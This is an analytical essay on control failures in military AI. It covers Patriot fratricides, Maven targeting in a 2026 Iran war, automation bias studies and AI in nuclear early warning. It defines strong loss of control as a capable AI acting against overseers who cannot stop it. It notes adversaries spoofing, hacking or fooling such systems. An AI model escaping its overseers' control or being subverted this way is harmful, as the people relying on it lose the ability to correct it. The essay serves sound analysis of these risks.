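# Is Military AI the Worst Place for a Control Failure? Lethal Force, Adversaries and Escalation

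## The claim that military AI is the worst place for a control failure

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, sift intelligence and manage supplies. Some of it steers a drone into a vehicle. Much more of it puts a list or a map in front of an officer, who then decides. Analysts have worried about the safety of such software for a decade, and some of them hold that an AI system which slips out of its operators' control does more harm in the armed forces than it would anywhere else. The argument has five premises:

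1. Military AI acts on weapons with little delay. Few steps, and little time, separate a wrong output from the use of force.
2. Opponents work to make it err. They jam its signals (drown them out), spoof them (send false ones that the system takes for real), hack its software and disguise what its cameras see.
3. Its errors can look like attacks. A government that sees a foreign drone cross its border cannot easily tell a software fault from an order, and it may shoot back.
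4. Operators find the errors late, often because the evidence lies in territory that the enemy holds.
5. Armed forces loosen safeguards in war, which is also when they use the systems most.

People draw three conclusions from these premises and often fail to distinguish them. The most modest is that a control failure in military AI can kill many people. Premise 1 is almost enough to support this conclusion, and hardly anyone disputes it.

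A stronger conclusion is that military stakes differ in kind from civilian ones. On this view, a misfiring air-defence battery differs from a runaway trading program in more than the size of the loss, because an enemy is working against the battery and its error could start a war. This conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3, and both need a comparison with civilian life, where banks and power companies also face skilled attackers.

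The strongest conclusion is that no other use of AI could do as much harm by failing. Showing that military AI differs in kind from civilian AI does not establish this. Submarines differ in kind from lorries, for example, but lorries kill more people. To support the conclusion, one has to compare military AI with the civilian uses where failure could be worst, such as software that runs a power grid or helps to design viruses, and show that a military failure could do more harm.

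### What counts as a control failure

A control failure happens when a system behaves in a way its operators don't intend, and it lasts until they correct the system or it stops. The idea comes from Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre describes effective control as the operator's ability to predict what the system will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and to step in when it goes wrong. The definition of control failure includes minor cases, such as a thermostat overheating an empty house.

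In the strong sense, loss of control means that a capable AI system keeps acting against its overseers' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. A software bug in a missile battery does not meet this definition, even if it kills many people. Scharre mentions the strong sense only in a footnote, where he says that future general AI would bring "other potentially more serious challenges". The two senses are easy to confuse, because writers use "loss of control" for both, and there is far more evidence for the weak one.

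How much harm a failure does depends partly on how people can intervene. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before the machine proceeds. A person "on the loop" watches the machine, which continues unless they halt it. A person "out of the loop" cannot approve or halt its actions in time. These labels describe a system's design, and practice may differ. Scharre gives the example of a driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic. If the driver is not paying attention, he writes, the wheel gives "merely the illusion of control". He adds that approval in the loop counts only if the person has enough information to judge and is not just signing off.

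An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without a human choosing each one. The US government has given the United Nations much the same definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics find this definition too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It clearly covers the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The Harpy follows simple rules and uses no modern AI, so autonomy and AI are separate properties of a weapon.

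A decision-support system, by contrast, finds, ranks or describes targets or threats for people who then decide. Because it doesn't fire anything itself, it can fall outside debates about autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, was early to point out this gap. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), it cautioned that the usual definition may prove too narrow once software is closely involved in choosing targets and planning strikes before launch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would close the gap with a test based on behaviour. They want extra oversight for any system that cannot function without machine learning, carries the risks peculiar to it (such as failing in unfamiliar terrain), and contributes to or advises on the use of lethal force, with or without a human check.

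That test is sensible for regulators, but the old distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support still matters to premise 1. The delay between error and force depends on the machine in an autonomous weapon, whereas with decision support a person can catch the error first. The more carefully that person checks, the weaker the premise is for decision support.

### From detection to strike

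Soldiers call the steps of a strike the kill chain. US doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a missile launcher mounted on a lorry, the chain starts when an analyst, or a program that scans drone video, finds a shape that could be a launcher. Analysts fix it by establishing what and where it is. Sensors track it as it moves. At the targeting step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the rules of engagement (orders that say when and against whom soldiers may use force) and ask a commander to approve. Engaging means firing. The last step, battle damage assessment, establishes what the strike hit and what it did.

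Decision-support software speeds up the targeting steps that come before firing. An autonomous weapon carries out most of those steps itself after launch, so humans only choose an area and a type of target in advance.

A mistake at the start of the chain carries through every later step unless somebody rechecks it. Even with flawless tracking and a precise bomb, the building hit can be a school, as in the US strike on Minab in Iran. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, attributes that error to data that were probably outdated.

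### Where the argument came from

The argument began in accident research with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex and tightly coupled systems will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads quickly and directly to the next, leaving little slack to intervene. John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, applied this idea to weapons in a 2014 conference talk. Scharre cited the talk and thanked Borrie for comments on his own study. Both men then attended the expert meeting behind UNIDIR's 2016 paper, so the argument's two founding texts, Scharre's study and the UNIDIR paper, are not independent.

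Scharre's study already contains the first three premises. He lists hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable behavior, and he names unintended escalation among the possible results of a failure. His central claim is that autonomous weapons carry "a qualitatively different degree of risk" from equivalent weapons that keep a person in the loop, because a failing system could do more harm before anyone corrects it when nobody approves each shot. He calls this harm "damage potential". The comparison supports keeping people in the loop but has no bearing on whether weapons are more dangerous than power grids.

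Scharre treats the person who authorises each engagement as a natural fail-safe, but UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines can prevent accidents on their own. Its paper cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes left operators with a heavier mental load and a poorer understanding of what the system was doing. Its examples of catastrophe in complex systems are Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. These are good evidence that tightly coupled systems fail, but since none of the four was a weapon, they count against the idea that such failure is unique to the armed forces.

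Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, went further in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expects the American security establishment to lose control of what it creates a number of times, through accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody designed. He concludes that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit". He argues that military superiority deters attacks but not accidents, and that new technology soon spreads to states that spend less on safety, so he wants the United States to help its opponents control their own systems. Danzig does not rank military AI first either. He groups AI with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things whose accidental release would cross borders.

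Eckersley (2018) wrote *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, two months after Google said it would leave the Pentagon's Project Maven. He names four dangers of military AI. Opponents can fool machine-learning systems, for instance with markings that make a turtle register as a rifle. They can also hack these systems, and because weapons share code, someone who takes over one drone may be able to take over all of them. Systems that learn by trial and error behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. The greatest danger, in his view, is that rival states' automated systems will interact in ways nobody can model and start or widen a war by accident. His technical examples, such as a game-playing program that circles for bonus points and never finishes the race, reflect the AI of 2018, and the field has moved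 a long way since, but his worry about interacting systems depends much less on them.

Eckersley advises militaries to apply machine learning outside the kill chain, to logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. In his view, the danger depends on the task a system performs, not on whether a military uses it.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Project Maven continued after Google left and grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that is now central to how the US military commands its forces. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the system combines drone video, in which computer vision picks out objects, with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data into one operating picture. In the terms above, it is a decision-support system. The Marine Corps opened it to authorised staff at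 every level on October 1, 2026, and the contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

Maven's use has grown with the war against Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who said that the platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. One of them, the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The pace was even faster at the start of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Stanley's figure, "helped" covers everything from proposing a target to displaying one that an analyst had found by hand, and the officials who give the Maven numbers are also promoting the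 platform.

O'Connor's sources include former officials who say that the AI largely did what its makers programmed it to do, while the people around it may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, much of what went wrong in Iran was not a control failure. It is also unclear whether such software makes strikes more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm rose after the software arrived, though that alone does not show that the software caused the rise.

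Maven has meanwhile replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This consolidation makes staff work easier, but it also raises the risk of common-mode failure, in which many units fail in the same way because they share a flaw. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes the next layer, already in progress, of software agents meant to propose new targets almost at once.

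Analysts also use chatbots. In spring 2026 an analyst used AI to prepare an intelligence report which falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military made plans to act on it, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Military planes were in the air before anyone caught the mistake. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises the CNN story. Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

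He also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI, but she thinks they can now be more confident while knowing less about where their data came from. The account rests on unnamed sources, and how the error came to light is unknown. Still, it shows that a program with no connection to any weapon can set military forces in motion.

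Autonomy in the strict sense is most visible in drones. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then crash into a target, have been widely used in Ukraine, and the Russian Lancet reportedly picks out targets with AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu as deployed, based on public data that end in 2024. In a common design called terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target over a video link, and software holds the aim for the last stretch of the flight, where jamming tends to cut the link. Once the software locks on, the pilot is out of the loop. Besides causing errors, jamming gives armies a reason to build weapons that no longer need a signal from their operators, and such weapons are harder to call back.

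On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the United States plans to bring all this under an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, explains that the target date for establishing it is October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon first needs legislation from Congress. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects this and Hegseth's other initiatives to be a long process. The hardware is further along than the organisation. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) relays the Pentagon's account that an existing drone programme has already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the Iran war.

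## How quickly a machine's output becomes the use of force

Premise 1, that little time and few steps separate a wrong output from the use of force, rests on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Perrow called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so somebody can sort out a lost exam paper, even if it causes trouble for weeks. In a complex system that is tightly coupled and lacks that slack, small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone can stop it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

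The standard example, for which Scharre gives timings, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened, as it should have, and stuck. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. The slack in a system therefore depends on both how fast the machinery runs and how long people need to understand a fault.

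Perrow's claim is hard to test, because "sooner or later" fits a plant that fails every year as well as one that fails once in a thousand years. A rival line of research studies organisations that run such systems for years with few accidents. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples. Two of those three are military, so armed forces can evidently manage tight coupling if they work at it. But Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist whose work on the Patriot air-defence system goes back more than 35 years, does not count Patriot units among the reliable organisations.

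### Three systems compared

Military systems differ enormously in how much slack they leave.

| System | From the machine's output to the effect | Where a person can step in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Software classifies a radar track as a ballistic missile. A launcher fires within seconds, and the interceptor steers itself to the target. | Beforehand, by choosing the mode or keeping launchers on standby. Afterwards, by halting the launch or aborting the interceptor in flight. |
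| Harpy loitering munition | The crew launches it towards an area. It can search for more than two and a half hours, and when it detects a radar it dives. | Before launch. Afterwards the crew may have no way to recall it. |
| Planned strike with decision-support software | Software marks a building as a possible target. Analysts check it, staff choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm, a commander approves, and an aircraft flies there. This takes hours or days. | At every step, provided that somebody rechecks what the building is. |

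Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are few other objects it could hit. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement.

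The Harpy dives almost as soon as its seeker detects a radar, so its long flight gives nobody time to intervene. Hours can pass between the last human decision and the dive, and in that time a friendly unit can drive into the search area and switch on its own radar. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so what the crew knew at launch is probably still true when it hits.

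In a planned strike, people have time to catch the software's mistakes before force is used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a policy brief that these mistakes affect the use of force indirectly, by giving bad information to the people who decide. But both the time and the number of people involved are shrinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the Iran war the Maven system got information to senior commanders in minutes, where it used to take hours or days. Before the war, an Army corps with Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 in 2003.

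At the Pentagon's figure of roughly 340 targets a day, 20 people each working eight hours could spend 28 minutes checking each target, and 43 people could spend an hour. These staff numbers are examples, not reports of how many people checked targets in Iran. Commanders can evidently make more time for checking in a planned strike by adding staff, but adding staff would not give them more time to respond to an incoming ballistic missile.

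### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The official British account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Tornado, a strike aircraft with a crew of two, was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio query, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A simpler, unencrypted IFF code might have worked instead, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

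As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. So the crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried it, got no answer, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

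A person approved that shot and followed procedure in doing so. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any missile was fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April, a battery's radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is sure that the director only meant to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at any active threat, and the first available one did. There was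 no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker instead detected a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the director had either never known which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten it under pressure. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not hold the operators responsible, according to a December 2004 newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database.

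Patriot batteries made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides (mistaken killings of one's own or allied forces). Yet the system almost never mistook a friend for an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explains why both statements are true. The coalition had about 60 batteries in the field and flew 41,000 sorties. If every battery had tracked every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. If the system mistakenly fired once per million encounters, it would be expected to fire at two or three friendly aircraft. Added to the nine shots at real missiles, that would make about one shot in five wrong, which is close to what happened. Two shootdowns are too few to estimate an error rate, but when friends outnumber enemies by 4,000 to one, many of the alarms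 from even a very accurate classifier will be false.

Testing can hardly rule out errors this rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in a million encounters, testers need about three million encounters without an error.

The shootdowns fit Perrow's theory less clearly than Scharre and Hawley suggest when they call them normal accidents. Nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. But IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, according to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Much of what went wrong with the Tornado came from known weaknesses that the Army had not fixed. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Perrow's,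 because an organisation can fix known weaknesses.

Any assessment of the automation also has to include the missiles it stopped. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles hurt anyone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice. The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

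Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest military experiment on this, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

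Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

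These figures measure reliance, which is not quite the same as bias, because changing an answer on good advice is not a mistake. The participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they were poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues later ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of rounds, against 23% for the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested, while the public largely ignored how well it had been tested. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The paper concludes that the cadets'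 trust was better calibrated and suggests that their training may be the reason.

That may be right, but the cadets also identified the aircraft correctly in 77% of the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, so they had more reason to stick with their first answer. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between.

Neither experiment closely reproduces a Patriot crew's working conditions, which a general who dealt with the aftermath of the shootdowns described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Ten rounds on a screen don't produce that kind of boredom, or the trust that builds up when a machine has been right for months. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. More accurate software could therefore make the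 remaining errors harder to catch.

### Whether human approval breaks the coupling

The obvious reply to premise 1 is that requiring a person to approve each shot restores the chance to catch errors before force is used. The rate of wrong shots is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses, so in principle an approver who catches nine errors in ten cuts wrong shots by 90%.

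To catch errors, though, the approver needs information that the machine hasn't already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a computer-generated symbol and a failed IFF query, both of which the computer had too. They had no direct link to battalion headquarters and little idea of what else was in the sky. The British inquiry thought that knowing more about the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Without that knowledge, their approval mostly repeated the computer's judgment. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

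A similar mistake happened 21 years later with a person firmly in charge. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi cruise missile. About a minute later, a second missile from the ship passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. It also found that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for some time, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The captain had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information he needed to know that he should.

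People also make such mistakes without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his platoon to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close combat on the ground, but allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as structured airspace. However, the airspace over Kuwait was supposed to be structured in 2003, when a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet there.

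Human approval also takes time. Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who insisted on approving each shot would fall behind. Approval therefore helps most in planned strikes, which already allow time for it, and least in missile defence, where the coupling is tightest. Even in planned strikes, its value depends on how long people spend on it, which is disputed in the case of Israel's Lavender targeting system. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

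### Civilian systems with as little slack

Many civilian machines leave people less time to react than a Patriot battery does. A car on a motorway covers 30 metres in a second. Protective relays on a power grid can cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and trading programs act in thousandths of a second, as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 showed. Civilian operators misread automation too. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. They knew within 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Perrow's own main example was a civilian power station. The objection therefore succeeds as far as speed is concerned, and premise 1 does not distinguish military AI from civilian systems.

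A more plausible difference is that weapons more often lack a safe way to stop, though some of the most dangerous civilian machines share this problem. A self-driving car can often pull over and an exchange can halt trading, but an air-defence crew that holds fire may let a missile through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more of them. Among civilian machines, an airliner can't stop in mid-air, and the core at Three Mile Island went on producing heat after the reactor had shut down.

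A weapon's output is lethal by design. Most software errors in a car cause a missed turn or a needless stop, and someone dies only if something else also goes wrong. When a Patriot battery fires at the wrong aircraft, the aircrew's only hope is that the missile misses. This makes each error more dangerous, but the harm can still be limited. Each of the two mistaken Patriot engagements in 2003 destroyed a single aircraft. How much harm tight coupling between a machine's output and the use of force can do depends on the weapon, and analysts worry most about nuclear war, where leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning.

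## AI between nuclear warning and nuclear launch

A nuclear launch, like a conventional strike, is the last step in a chain that starts with a sensor. In the United States, satellites and radars detect what may be missiles, and crews at early-warning centres assess whether an attack is under way. The defence secretary and senior officers then join the President in an emergency conference to describe the attack and set out the options. The President needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, according to a primer from the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers. He identifies himself with a personal code and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, whose crews launch the weapons.

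Missiles fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the US coast would take about 15. The President could retaliate after they land, but the United States also keeps an option called launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after the enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads destroy them. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) suggest that Strategic Air Command already favoured firing on warning in 1968, because Soviet submarine missiles might otherwise stop US missiles from launching. The option entered the main US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

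How long the President has to decide depends on how long the launch takes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles. A 1975 RAND report in the Archive's collection gives about seven minutes from the President's decision until the missiles reach high altitude. Subtracting these times from the flight times gives the following limits.

| | Attack from Russian territory | Attack from a submarine near the coast |
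| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time of the incoming missiles | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Left for warning, advice and decision if US missiles need 2 minutes | 28 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Left if they need 7 minutes | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

US submarines take longer to fire, about 12 minutes by NTI's figures. But a submarine hidden at sea doesn't have to fire before the attack lands, as long as an order can still reach it.

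The President gets only part of the remaining time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than 10 minutes, while an NTI timeline of a Russian attack leaves him two or three minutes at most after officers have checked for a false alarm. Once he sends the order, he cannot take it back.

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) names two dangers in this haste: the President might fail to respond to a real attack, or he might respond to a false one. The essay proposes "decide under attack", in which the President could order a response that forces carry out later. Defenders of the present system reply that he can already delay, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. They are right that nothing compels him to hurry. But he can save the land-based missiles only by hurrying, and those missiles are staying. The defence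 act for fiscal 2026 made a minimum of 400 deployed missiles permanent law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*

### Where AI enters the chain

AI could affect a nuclear launch in two ways. A state could delegate the launch to software, which would fire the weapons or order others to fire them. Or software could influence a human decision by producing the warnings or advice a leader receives. No nuclear-armed state is known to have delegated a launch to AI, but AI influence on a leader's decision is much harder to rule out.

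The best public survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Saalman links AI to Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, where it would help crews interpret what they see. In the United States, she finds signs of AI in diagnostics for nuclear communications, bomber maintenance and warhead stockpile management. India's official documents contain little about nuclear uses of AI. Much of this evidence comes from media and industry reports, which may use the term "AI" loosely, and a failure in a maintenance program would be far removed from a launch order.

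At the detection step, the main proposal is software that recognises a missile launch faster than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, points out that earlier detection would give a leader more time to think. Some Chinese academics whom Saalman cites also expect AI to make early warning more reliable. When a leader has eight minutes to decide, even one extra minute would be valuable. However, the leader gains that minute only if his officers trust the software enough not to use the extra time checking its output.

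AI advice is harder to trace because it can reach a leader through any intelligence report. Keating uses the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship to argue that having a human in the loop is of limited reassurance when AI has shaped what that human believes.

Software already handles part of the transmission step. In the American system Horowitz describes, a person had to activate the emergency message, and machines then carried the launch order to commanders in the field.

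A state could also put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed vehicle. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years off an enemy's coast, although Horowitz notes a dispute over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. The United States chose a crewed design for its new B-21 bomber. The general in charge of its nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Even if humans keep the authority to fire, an uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to notice a malfunction.

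### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to delegating a launch, with a Cold War system called Perimeter. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, Perimeter would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

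On this account, Perimeter would automatically detect an attack, check whether the leadership was still there, transfer authority and transmit the order, but it left the launch itself to officers. They would have had little basis for judging the order, because it would have reached them only if the system had classified their superiors as dead or cut off.

Perimeter used no machine learning, and it was meant to do more than act faster. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Perimeter could therefore have made a hasty decision in Moscow less likely, but it also added the risk that the system would mistake an accident and a broken telephone line for a war. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how reliable the system was, which nobody has established from public sources.

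### Learning from attacks that never happened

An early-warning program based on machine learning needs examples to learn from. Missile tests and space launches provide enough examples of single launches, but there has never been a mass nuclear attack. Horowitz therefore expects developers to train such programs on simulated data, which makes hidden flaws more likely. An enemy could also tamper with the data or feed the sensors false signals.

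When real attacks are this rare, even a system that detects every one can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and that a system catches every attack but raises one false alarm per decade. Over a thousand years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could raise only one false alarm in a thousand years. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was that low, testers would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without a false alarm. Simulations can cover that much time, but they include only the confusing situations that their designers thought of.

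People face the same odds, and they have never seen a mass attack either. But they can ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a computer's warning of American missiles as a malfunction. Such scepticism is harder to justify in a crisis, when a real attack is more plausible.

Horowitz thinks people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because officers may stop looking for errors, or governments may cut the number of officers who look. He recommends training and education to reach the last stage sooner. But that stage also depends on experience, and watch officers can learn a system's false alarm rate in peacetime but not whether it would recognise an attack.

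The shortage is worse for software that advises on what to do next. A language model can draw on a great deal of writing about nuclear crises, but no real crisis has ended in a nuclear exchange, so researchers have had to study these models in simulated ones.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom had already joined the United States in a similar statement, and Horowitz lists all four countries among the states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

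The United States made its broadest promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits it to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover warning and advice as well as the launch itself. But an officer who passes on a program's assessment still counts as a human in the loop, even if he cannot tell whether the assessment is right.

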